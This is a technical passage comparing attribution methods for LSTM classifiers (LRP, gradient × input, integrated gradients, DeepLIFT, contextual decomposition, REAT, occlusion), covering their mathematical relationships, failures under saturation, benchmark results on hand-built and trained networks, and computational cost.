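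For an LSTM with one unit, where $z_t$ is the input to the candidate at word $t$, the relevance that reaches a word through the candidate and the cell is

$$u\, o_T\, \frac{\tanh c_T}{c_T}\, (f_{t+1} \cdots f_T)\, i_t\, \frac{\tanh z_t}{z_t}\, W_g x_t$$

The corresponding part of gradient × input is

$$u\, o_T\, (1-\tanh^2 c_T)\, (f_{t+1} \cdots f_T)\, i_t\, (1-\tanh^2 z_t)\, W_g x_t$$

The two formulas differ only in the two slopes.

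The same substitution also works for the simple recurrent network that retained "superb" for ten steps with a recurrent weight of 2. Once its state has settled at 0.9575, each step multiplies the derivative by 2 × 0.083, or about 0.17. The secant's slope there is 0.5, so each step multiplies the relevance factor by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and leaves it unchanged. LRP gives "superb" 0.9575, exactly the change from setting its vector to zero. With a recurrent weight of 0.5, where the network loses the word, LRP gives 0.0007, which is again the change from removing it. At least in this network, LRP distinguishes a derivative that has shrunk from a word that has been lost.

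LRP makes a finite comparison inside every unit, between the unit's actual input and an input of zero, because the secant's slope is the average slope of the tanh between 0 and $z$. A lack of comparison therefore can't explain why LRP works. LRP counts as perturbation-free because it changes no words and needs no second pass. But the network may be unable to reach the zero reference. In an LSTM with biases, there may be no sentence for which all the units' inputs are zero at once.

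### Is it a gradient after all?

Ancona and colleagues prove that the substitution holds for any network of weighted sums and activation functions $f$. In such a network, LRP equals the input times a modified derivative, in which $f(z)/z$ replaces every slope $f'(z)$. The proof works backwards one layer at a time. If the relevance of each unit in a layer is its output times the modified derivative, rule 2 makes the same true of the layer below. The proof assumes that $\epsilon$ is negligible and that each sum includes its bias. A programmer can therefore compute LRP with standard software by changing the slope used for each activation function.

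Ancona and colleagues describe LRP as gradient-based on this account, but LRP need not fail where the gradient fails. Saturation damages the slopes, which LRP replaces, and leaves intact the weights and paths through the network that LRP shares with the derivative. The result is also not a derivative of the network in the ordinary sense, because the chain rule doesn't hold for average slopes. Their product is generally not the average slope of the whole function. In a footnote, Ancona and colleagues restrict the label "gradient-based" to particular activation functions.

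Their theorem also excludes units that multiply two signals, which every LSTM has. They write that the gate rule of Arras and colleagues prevents the use of the modified chain rule and requires custom code. But the modified chain rule works if the backward pass also treats each gate as a constant. The derivative of the product with respect to the signal is then the gate's value, and multiplying this derivative by the signal assigns all the product's relevance to the signal. LRP for an LSTM is therefore gradient × input with secant slopes and gates held constant.

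The gates must be frozen for the relevance to add up to the output. For a product $g \cdot s$, the ordinary derivative times the input is $g \cdot s$ for both the gate $g$ and the signal $s$, so together they receive twice the amount being divided. Ancona and colleagues used ordinary derivatives at these products when they tested LRP on an LSTM. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that this violates the conservation of relevance and makes the results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

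The gate rule also avoids a problem with the sigmoid. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ grows without bound in magnitude as $z$ approaches zero. At $z = 0.1$ it is already 5.25, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that in networks with sigmoid units, LRP concentrates its scores on a few features and fails to produce meaningful maps. In a standard LSTM, all the sigmoids are in the gates, which receive no relevance, so this ratio never enters the calculation.

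### Why the equivalence fails for LSTMs

A different result does equate LRP with gradient × input in any network whose only activation functions are *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. Poerner and colleagues state the condition in this form. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The two methods agree because the tangent and the secant have the same slope. For a positive input, the line from the origin to the point on the curve lies along the curve, so both slopes are 1. For a negative input, both are 0.

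Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) gave a proof by cancellation in *Not Just a Black Box*. At each layer, rule 2 multiplies by a unit's contribution and divides by the output of the unit above. That output appears in the numerator at the next step and cancels, eventually leaving only the input and the product of the weights. With a tanh, the numerator contains $\tanh(z)$ and the denominator $z$, so they don't cancel.

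They claim that LRP is equivalent to gradient × input for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. Take the piecewise linear function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, its tangent has a slope of 0 and its secant a slope of 0.5, so gradient × input is 0 and LRP gives 1. The proof covers only rectification and pooling, and the claim holds for those. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues described the original LRP rules as equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor, without even restricting the claim to piecewise linear functions. Arras and colleagues call this inaccurate because an LSTM has activation functions that are not piecewise linear, as well as products. In "superb film", LRP gives "superb" a score about 460 times as high as gradient × input does.

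### Measuring from a reference input

*DeepLIFT*, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in both papers, makes the reference explicit. The user chooses a reference input, often all zeros, runs the network on it, and records the value of every unit. For a unit whose input is $z$ on the real text and $\bar z$ on the reference, the method's Rescale rule uses the slope

$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

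Shrikumar and colleagues call such a ratio a *multiplier* and show that multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do. As $z$ approaches $\bar z$, the ratio approaches the derivative. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT agrees with LRP when the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and every activation function is zero at zero. Those conditions make every reference value zero, so both secants start at the origin.

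With biases, the two methods can differ greatly. Suppose a bias adds 3 to a candidate's input and a word adds 1. LRP starts its secant at 0 and gives the word $1 \times \tanh(4)/4$, or 0.25. DeepLIFT starts at 3, where the unit would be without the word, and gives it $\tanh(4) - \tanh(3)$, or 0.004. Removing the word changes the candidate by only 0.004. The bias had already saturated the unit, so the near-zero derivative was right here, and LRP's secant from 0 replaces it with a score that is too high, unless one wants the word's share of the input rather than its effect.

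DeepLIFT needs the values from a second input, so it is not perturbation-free. The 2016 paper cites the nearly flat gates of recurrent networks as a reason for the method and gives a rule for products, which multiplies each factor's change by the average value of the other. If a gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its signal rises from 0 to 1, the product rises by 0.9, and the rule assigns 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 of that to the signal and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the gate. However, according to Arras and colleagues, DeepLIFT's developers later considered its extension to recurrent networks an open question.

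Ancona and colleagues tested a version that applies the Rescale rule to activation functions and ordinary derivatives to products. Its scores no longer add up to the output. In their example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, inputs of 3 and 2 with a reference of zeros give an output of 4, but each input scores 4. Poerner and colleagues instead combined the Rescale rule with LRP's gate rule, which avoids this double counting.

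### Contextual decomposition

In LRP, a gate is a fixed number and the words that set it get nothing. *Contextual decomposition* (CD), which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*, divides the input and forget gates as well. The user first chooses a word or phrase. As the network reads the text, the method splits each cell and hidden state into a part $\beta$, which comes from the phrase alone, and a part $\gamma$, which involves anything else:

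$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The phrase's score is $u \cdot \beta_T$. To carry the split forward, CD has to divide the output of each tanh and sigmoid among the parts of its input. There are at most four: the current word, the phrase's part of the hidden state, the rest of the hidden state, and the bias. CD uses Shapley averaging over these parts, which removes the dependence on reading order in Murdoch and Szlam's earlier score. For two parts, the share of the first is

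$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If there is a bias, the method always adds it first, which improved the results. Like the secant, these differences remain large when the unit is saturated. The method evaluates the tanh at values the unit never received, such as $y_1$ alone, but it takes all of them from one pass on the real text.

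Once the gate and the candidate are sums, their product is a sum of smaller products. Suppose the input gate is 0.9, with 0.5 from the bias, 0.3 from the phrase and 0.1 from other words, and the candidate is 0.8, with 0.6 from the phrase and 0.2 from the other words. The network writes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. CD assigns to the phrase any product of two phrase parts, or of a phrase part and a bias, so the phrase gets (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.48. The remaining 0.24 goes to $\gamma$, including 0.12 from the other words alone and 0.12 from the interaction, where the phrase's gate part multiplies the other words' candidate part, or the reverse.

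The forget gate works the same way, with the old cell in place of the candidate. The output gate remains whole and multiplies both parts, because splitting it didn't improve the results. If both factors have biases, their product also goes to $\gamma$.

Keeping the interactions separate makes it possible to study combinations of words. For "isn't a bad film", Murdoch, Liu and Yu score the whole phrase and subtract the scores of the negation and of what it negates. The difference measures the effect of combining them. LRP has no such quantity because it divides the whole logit among individual words and biases.

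CD's scores for separate words need not add up to the logit. For any one phrase, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the logit, but each word has its own $\gamma$. When five words each add 1 to a cell, CD compares each word with the other four together and gives it 0.38, so the total is 1.9 for an output of 1. The overview in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* lists the logit as the sum of CD's word scores, which is not true in general.

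Saturated gates can also distort the split. Suppose a forget gate has a bias of zero, and the phrase and the other words each add 4 to its input. The gate is almost 1, and the phrase alone would have brought it to 0.98. But the averaging credits 0.5 to the bias and about 0.25 to each side, so only three quarters of the phrase's old content stays in $\beta$ and the rest is counted as an interaction. Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make CD's linear split inaccurate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the method as an approximation because it is uncertain how much credit belongs to a phrase's own part and how much to its interactions.

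### Decomposing the hidden state directly

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, return to the simpler idea of a sum over time steps. Their method, REAT, writes each hidden state as a part kept from the previous one plus new evidence from the current word, $h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$. A word's score is its new evidence multiplied by every later $\alpha$:

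$$\text{score}_t = u \cdot \big[ (h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_T \big]$$

In a GRU this form is exact, with the update gate as $\alpha_t$, because the hidden state also serves as the memory. An LSTM keeps its memory in a separate cell and computes the hidden state by applying a tanh to the cell and multiplying by the output gate. Du and colleagues approximate the cell by $h_t / o_t$, which gives $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$.

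That approximation treats $\tanh(c)$ as $c$, so it is least accurate when the cell is saturated. If the current word adds nothing and a forget gate of 0.5 reduces the cell from 2 to 1, the tanh falls only from 0.96 to 0.76. With an output gate of 1, REAT calculates that 0.48 should remain and wrongly attributes the other 0.28 to the current word. The ratio of output gates can also push $\alpha$ above 1, although Du and colleagues define it as between 0 and 1.

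The sum of the scores doesn't reveal such errors. Each hidden state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores add up to the logit for any $\alpha$. For the same reason, REAT's score for a phrase is the sum of its words' scores. Du and colleagues present phrase scores as capturing combinations such as "not dislike", but their formula, unlike CD's, has no term for interactions.

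For "superb film", every decomposition puts the right word first.

| Method | superb | film |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0015 | 0.0531 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's score | 0.6166 | 0.2067 |
| REAT | 0.5974 | 0.2259 |
| LRP | 0.6734 | 0.1499 |
| CD | 0.6781 | 0.1452 |

Murdoch and Szlam's score and REAT credit "film" with everything the network added at that word, while LRP and CD pass part of it back to "superb" through the hidden state. LRP and CD agree closely here partly because the gates in this example don't depend on the words. When the gates do depend on the words, LRP still assigns no relevance to the gates, while CD divides their contribution between the phrase and its context.

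## Tests on networks with known answers and on sentiment classifiers

Anyone can check the scores for "superb film" by hand, because the network has one unit and the text has two words. A trained sentiment classifier is far too large for that. If LRP and gradient × input rank the words of a review differently, a developer who doesn't know how the classifier produced its output can't tell which ranking is wrong. One solution is to set a network's weights by hand, so that the right scores are known before testing any method.

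### An LSTM that counts letters

Hao built four such LSTMs in 2020 and scored their inputs with occlusion, derivative saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. The inputs are strings of letters or brackets, with each symbol encoded as a one-hot vector. The simplest network uses its one cell as a counter to compute whether *a* occurs more often than *b*. Its gates all stay at almost exactly 1, and each *a* adds tanh(0.5), or 0.46, to the cell, while each *b* subtracts the same amount. The logit for "true" is the tanh of the cell's final value, and the logit for "false" is a constant. The two letters should therefore get scores of equal size and opposite sign.

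Gradient × input and integrated gradients give this result. Occlusion comes close, but the final tanh slightly distorts its scores. In *aaabb*, removing an *a* lowers the logit from 0.43 to 0, while removing a *b* raises it only to 0.73, so *a* scores 0.43 and *b* scores −0.30.

Derivative saliency is zero for every letter here because of how Hao computes it, not because of saturation. Hao adds up the entries of the derivative, and the positive entry for *a* cancels the equally large negative entry for *b*. Taking the length of the derivative instead would give a value well above zero, but it would be no more useful, because it would be the same for every letter in the string.

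### A gate saturates before a candidate

The second task is to decide whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, with any number of other letters in between. The string *accb* qualifies because of its first and last letters. Hao built two networks for this task. The first has seven counters, of which four count the letters and three count each *b*, *c* or *d* that completes a pair. In *accb*, the *a* raises its own count, which opens an input gate. The open gate then lets the *b* raise a counter for completed pairs.

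Each letter's candidate is $\tanh(u)$, where the constant $u$ sets the strength of the letter's input. The following scores for *accb* are calculated from the published weights, using an accurate value for the integral.

| $u$ | Gradient × input, *a* | Gradient × input, *b* | Integrated gradients, *a* | Integrated gradients, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.000008 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
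| 4 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0000015 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Saturation removes the score of *a* first, because that letter acts through a gate. At $u = 1$, the gate's input is about 14, and its slope is below one millionth. The candidate for *b* flattens later. By $u = 8$, both scores are below 0.00001, the level at which Hao's heatmaps show zero, yet the logit has risen from 0.53 to 0.76. (Hao describes the networks for all the tested values of $u$ as identical classifiers. At the lowest value, 0.6, the gate opens only to 0.28, which leaves the logit for "true" below the one for "false", so that network gets *accb* wrong.)

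Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$, and Hao concluded that the method resists saturation much better. But its heatmaps at $u = 8$, 16 and 64 looked different, even though the three networks behave almost identically on real strings. Hao took this as a practical failure of *implementation invariance*, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same scores.

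Numerical error is a more likely explanation. As the letters fade in from zero, all three networks pass through the same internal states at different speeds, so their exact scores are the same. At $u = 64$, the gate opens about 1% of the way along the path. Fifty evenly spaced points, the first of them at 2%, miss the opening and give *a* a score of 0 and *b* a score of 0.19. The two scores add up to only 0.19, far below the logit of 0.76, so the sum check would reveal the error.

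LRP gives *b* the whole logit and *a* nothing, even at $u = 0.7$, because the *a* only opens a gate.

### Blank heatmaps for brackets

In the third task, the network reads an unfinished string of round and square brackets and names the next closing bracket. The answer depends on the last bracket still open. The LSTM keeps the open brackets in a stack, with one unit for the top item. The candidate for that unit is

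$$\tanh\big(m\,(2^k \alpha_t + \textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} 2^{j-1} h_j)\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of items the stack can hold and $m$ is a large constant. The number $\alpha_t$ is 1 for an opening round bracket, −1 for an opening square bracket and 0 for a closing one, and the $h_j$ are the items lower in the stack.

Derivative saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients are blank for every string Hao shows. LRP finds the matching bracket whenever there is one. If that bracket isn't the last symbol, the other open brackets also get scores, which shrink with the powers of 2 in the formula. Occlusion only sometimes finds the matching bracket.

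The blank heatmaps are correct for the first two methods, because the derivative is close to zero, but for integrated gradients they must be a numerical error whenever a bracket is still open. The logits for both closing brackets are zero with an all-zero input, and the logit for the correct closing bracket is tanh(1), or 0.76, with a real string. The exact scores must add up to that difference, so they can't all be zero. If $m$ is 50, as in the letter networks, and the stack holds four items, a newly opened bracket drives its candidate with a weight of 800. The candidate then makes nearly all of its rise in the first 0.4% of the path, where integration with an ordinary number of steps samples no points.

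The sum doesn't show whether accurate scores would single out the matching bracket. We also can't use it to detect an error when every bracket is closed, since the logit for "none" is 0.76 for both the string and the all-zero input.

### The network that defeated every method

Hao's second network for the letter pairs gives the same answers as the one with counters, but it does so by simulating a *finite automaton*, a machine that changes state with each letter. The hidden state records the automaton's current state and the last letter. The forget gate clears the cell at every step, so earlier letters affect the next state only through the input gates.

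Gradient × input and LRP both give a score only to the last letter. Gradient × input fails because the gates are saturated, and LRP fails because it never passes relevance through a gate. The integrated gradients look erratic to Hao. Since the gates are very steep here too, an inaccurate integral may be part of the problem.

Occlusion gives scores to letters that don't matter. A zero vector writes nothing to the cell, so the hidden state becomes zero, which is how the network represents the automaton's starting state. Occluding the *c* in *acb* therefore also erases the network's record of the *a*, and the *c* gets a positive score. Omission, which Hao didn't test, would get this string right, because removing the *c* leaves the answer the same, while removing the *a* or the *b* changes the answer. In *aacb*, however, omission would miss both copies of *a*, because removing one leaves the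 other, which is enough.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues against such pass-or-fail verdicts, because any method will misrepresent the network's reasoning on some input. Hao also ran a graded test on the two pair-finding networks. The test removes the highest-scoring letter, recalculates the scores, and repeats both steps until no pair is left. The table shows the average share of the string removed over 100 random strings, where a lower share is better.

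| Method | Network with counters | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Derivative saliency (summed entries) | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the network with counters, and only occlusion beat random order on the automaton. The network with counters used $u = 0.7$, where gradient × input still works, so the 65.7% on that network doesn't measure the effect of strong saturation.

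These networks prove that the failures can happen, but trained LSTMs may work differently. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tested methods that score interactions between inputs and found that success on small formal languages may not predict success on natural language.

### When LRP goes blank

LRP also misses some letters in the network that compares *a* with *b*. If a string begins with equal numbers of the two letters, LRP gives every letter in that opening part a score of zero, as with the *aabb* in *aabbb*. Hao suspected that this happens because the cell returns to zero, and tested the idea on 1,000 random strings by loosening the gates so that the letters no longer cancel exactly. The last column is calculated from LRP's rule for dividing relevance.

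| Gate value | Average left in the cell | Accuracy | Strings with a blank opening | Relevance that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | 0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.998 | 0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% | 57% |
| 0.9997 | 0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% | 15% |
| 0.99995 | 0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.999994 | 0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The small constant $\epsilon$ in LRP's rule causes this. A cell with value $c$ has relevance $c \cdot m$, where $m$ here is the factor from later layers. LRP gives an earlier contribution $p$ the fraction $p/c$ of that relevance. Without $\epsilon$, $c$ would cancel and leave $p \cdot m$, however small $c$ was. With $\epsilon$, the result is also multiplied by $|c|/(|c|+\epsilon)$, which is close to 1 for an ordinary cell but close to zero when $|c|$ is much smaller than 0.001.

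Saturated gates matter here only because they make the letters cancel more exactly, and gates of 0.998 were already enough for nearly perfect accuracy with few blanks. The problem would also disappear if LRP were implemented differently. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) computes LRP as a modified gradient × input, which changes only the non-linear layers and never divides by a weighted sum. For *aabbb*, this gives each *a* 0.43 and each *b* −0.43, the pattern Hao expected.

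### Adding and subtracting numbers

In 2019, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to do arithmetic. Each input is a series of two-entry vectors. Two of the vectors hold the relevant numbers in their first entry, and the rest hold distracting numbers in their second. One task is to add the two relevant numbers, and the other is to subtract the later one from the earlier one, so the order matters. A correct explanation scores each relevant number at its own value, with a minus sign for the number subtracted, and scores every other position zero.

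Each task used 50 networks, trained on series of 4 to 10 steps and tested on series of 13 or 14. The table shows how much of the total score fell on the two marked positions and, for subtraction, the correlation between each marked position's score and its number. A perfect method would have correlations of 100% and −100%.

| Method | Share on marked positions, addition | Share on marked positions, subtraction | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number |
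|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 97.9% | −98.8% |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 99.0% | −69.0% |
| CD | 99.9% | 49.4% | −25.9% | −50.0% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 98.5% | −99.3% |
| LRP, half to the gate | 54.1% | 42.3% | 7.7% | −28.9% |
| LRP, in proportion to values | 18.1% | 15.0% | 3.1% | −8.4% |
| LRP, in proportion to absolute values | 18.0% | 15.1% | 1.2% | −23.0% |

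The four versions of LRP differ only in how they divide relevance where a gate multiplies a signal. On subtraction, the two proportional rules did no better than equal scores at every position, which would put about 15% on the two marked positions. Only the rule that gives the gate no relevance worked. A likely reason is that relevance sent to a gate passes back through its sigmoid, where the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ can become very large. The gates also depend on every input, including the distracting numbers.

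Gradient × input was almost certain to pass this test. If a network subtracts accurately, its output rises by 1 when the first number rises by 1, so the derivative is about 1 and gradient × input is about equal to the number. A network that had saturated between the number and the output couldn't have solved the task, so the result doesn't show how the method copes with that kind of saturation. Arras and colleagues note that the relationship is linear, and call the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

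They suggest that occlusion fails on subtraction because the training inputs always contained two marked numbers, and the network becomes unreliable when one is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because three quarters of occlusion's total score fell on the distracting positions, and occluding one of those leaves both marked numbers in place. The zero vector itself may be the cause. Every number in the subtraction task lay between 0.5 and 1, so the training data contained no step of zeros or anything close to it, whereas the numbers in the addition task lay on both sides of zero.

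They suspect that saturated gates caused CD's failure. The gates matter more in subtraction because the network has to treat two similar numbers differently depending on their order.

### Deleting words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues then tested a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They scored each word for the true class, deleted up to three words per sentence, and recorded how the accuracy changed over 1,849 sentences. In the first test, they started with correctly classified sentences and deleted the words with the highest scores, so accuracy should fall if the scoring method is good. In the second, they started with misclassified sentences and deleted the words with the lowest scores, so accuracy should rise.

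The results are on a scale where deleting random words counts as 0 and following the occlusion scores for the probability counts as 100.

| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative saliency | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

The other three LRP rules scored between −3 and 15. Derivative saliency did worse than random deletion in the second version because its scores have no sign. It gives the lowest scores to words that don't matter, but doing well on the test requires finding words that count against the true class.

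Gradient × input matched LRP on subtraction but fell well behind it here. Saturation could explain the change, since a sentiment classifier can saturate, but so could other differences between the tasks. CD failed on subtraction but reached 92 here. The arithmetic test checks the value of every score, while the deletion test checks only whether the strongest few words rank highest, so a method that divides the logit inaccurately can still do well if it ranks words like "dreadful" first.

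The scale favors occlusion because the test measures the same thing occlusion does. Occlusion's top-ranked word is by definition the one whose removal lowers the probability most. Arras and colleagues note this and therefore set occlusion at 100. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proves that occlusion reaches the best possible result on two measures of this type, so no other method would be needed if such a measure defined the quality of an explanation.

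The test can favour a wrong ranking. In the review with five equally strong words and a weak "watchable", occlusion ranks "watchable" first. Deleting "watchable" and two of the strong words lowers the output by 0.30, while deleting three strong words, which a better ranking by contribution would put first, lowers it by only 0.04. With a limit of three deletions, the test would therefore favour the occlusion scores. Hao's version has no such limit and recalculates the scores after each removal. In that version, integrated gradients beat occlusion on the network with counters.

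The deletion test also shares occlusion's other weakness, because it makes the network classify damaged sentences. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) observes that nearly all earlier tests of this kind remove or mask words, and proposes rewriting the highlighted words instead so that the text stays natural. But deletion is still a common benchmark. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) evaluates LRP on two sets of film reviews partly by how well it correlates with the effect of removing one token at a time. A low correlation could result from errors in either measure.

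In an earlier deletion test by Ancona and colleagues, also on a sentiment LSTM, occlusion and gradient × input tied for first and LRP did worse. Their version of LRP used ordinary derivatives at the gates, which is a likely reason for the different result, since the gate rule mattered so much in both 2019 tests.

### Finding the topic and finding the subject

In 2018, Poerner and colleagues avoided deletion by choosing texts where they knew roughly which words should matter. In the test on shuffled documents, the top-ranked word should come from a document of the predicted class. The other test uses Wikipedia sentences cut off just before a verb. An LSTM with 50 hidden units predicts whether the verb is singular or plural, and the top-ranked word should be the verb's subject. In "the link provided by the editor above", the right answer is "link", although "editor" is closer to the verb. The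 score includes only correct predictions, about 1.4 million in total.

The table shows the hit rates for the LSTMs, with scores for the logit.

| Method | Newsgroup topics | Yelp reviews | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Derivative saliency | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
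| Occlusion, seven words | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's score | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Derivative saliency was barely better than picking a random word on topics and slightly worse than random on Yelp. On verbs, it did worse than always picking the last word before the verb, which is right 66% of the time. The three measures based on decomposition did well on all three tasks.

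The two rows for occlusion show that redundant words are a problem in trained networks too. When Poerner and colleagues occluded seven neighbouring words at a time and averaged the results for each word, the hit rate for topics rose from 0.60 to 0.74. For verbs, where a single word usually decides the answer, the wider window blurred the scores and the hit rate fell from 0.86 to 0.63. To choose the window size, a user would have to know how the evidence is spread through the text.

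LIMSSE, introduced in the same paper, has a similar limit. It runs the network on 3,000 short extracts of up to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. It performed best on the topic task, but it can't detect a link between a subject and a verb that are too far apart to fit in one extract.

These tests leave the sentences intact, or at least grammatical, so they don't favour occlusion. Their weakness is that people decide in advance which words ought to matter. A positive review, for example, can contain negative sentences. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue to a plural verb, but the test would count choosing it as a miss. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* criticises such tests for confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones.

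In one newsgroup post, for example, LRP marked the writer's surname, Kolstad, as evidence for electronics. The person who had annotated the post did not, but a network could easily have learned the connection, because 11 of the 13 occurrences of the surname in the data are in posts about electronics. Poerner and colleagues argue that the errors make the absolute hit rates unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods. This is reasonable if the errors affect all methods alike, but they may count more against a method that is especially good at finding clues people overlook.

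### Larger and newer networks

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the verb test to a much larger, three-layer LSTM. They replaced its output layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural, so that other reasons for choosing a verb would not affect the scores. A method passes if the noun with the highest score agrees in number with the network's prediction. They ran similar tests on pronouns and gender, including some on passages of several hundred words.

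| Method, on the LSTM | Verbs in news text | Verbs in constructed sentences | Pronouns in long passages | Pronouns in constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Choosing nouns at random would pass about half the time, so gradient × input did worse than chance on all four. On the small 2018 LSTM, it had found the exact subject 73% of the time. This contrast supports Ding and Koehn's warning against applying results from small models to large ones, although the two tests count hits differently.

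*SmoothGrad* averages the scores over copies of the input (30 here) with random noise added. Its success suggests that the derivative at the exact input was not typical of the derivatives around it. Either saturation or a derivative that fluctuates sharply from point to point could cause this.

The LSTM fell furthest behind a transformer on the long passages, so Ding and Koehn conjecture that recurrence weakens the derivative over many steps. But SmoothGrad, which also relies on derivatives, still passed 80% of the time on those passages. The derivative may vanish at the real input, but derivatives at nearby points evidently still carried information across hundreds of words.

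They also replaced nouns with others of the same gender or number and checked whether the scores stayed similar. On the LSTM, integrated gradients were the most stable method, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. SmoothGrad usually identified the right noun, but its correlations were only 0.40 to 0.56, so its scores for the rest of the sentence were less consistent.

In 2025, Arras, Puri and colleagues repeated the verb test on transformers, using about 29,000 natural sentences. On the smaller of two GPT-2 models, gradient × input put the subject among its top two tokens 26% of the time, compared with 28% for random scores and 74% for LRP. On a BERT model, however, plain derivative saliency and the best LRP variant both reached 78%, so derivative saliency's poor results on LSTMs don't generalize to every network. The researchers list hand-built networks like Hao's among their suggestions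 for future work.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) warns against treating agreement between methods as confirmation. On a sentiment task, it scores internal features of GPT-2 instead of words. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the effects of changing the features directly. In pairs of sentences with a known difference, the scores detected added sentiment well above chance but barely detected its removal. The close match between LRP and DeepLIFT in the 2018 tests is therefore weak evidence that either is right, especially since both used the same gate rule.

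## What the alternatives cost

In the deletion test on film reviews, LRP found the strongest words almost as well as occlusion did, with far less computation. But LRP requires someone to decide in advance how relevance should pass through a gate.

### Counting LSTM steps

An *LSTM step* updates the cell and the hidden state for one word. Reading a sentence of $T$ words takes $T$ steps, and passing a derivative or relevance back to the words takes about $T$ more. Arras and colleagues therefore count $2T$ steps for derivative saliency, gradient × input and LRP. They count $T^2$ for occlusion and CD, because each word needs its own pass through the sentence. Integrated gradients repeat the derivative calculation at each of $m$ points on the path, which takes $2Tm$ steps.

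| Measure | Steps | 20 words | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative saliency, gradient × input, LRP | $2T$ | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Occlusion, CD | $T^2$ | 400 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | $100T$ | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients take the same number of steps when the sentence has $2m$ words. With 50 points, occlusion takes fewer steps below 100 words and more above. With 300 points, the two are equal at 600 words. The difference can be much larger when the network is hard to integrate. For the 11-word text in which the network retained "superb", an accurate integral takes more than 10,000 right endpoints, or 220,000 steps, while occlusion takes about 130.

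Occluding word 60 doesn't change anything the network computed for the first 59 words, so a program that has stored those states can start at word 60. This roughly halves the number of steps occlusion takes, to about 5,000 for 100 words. CD can also start at the chosen word, although each of its steps takes more computation than an ordinary one because it evaluates the squashing functions at several partial inputs.

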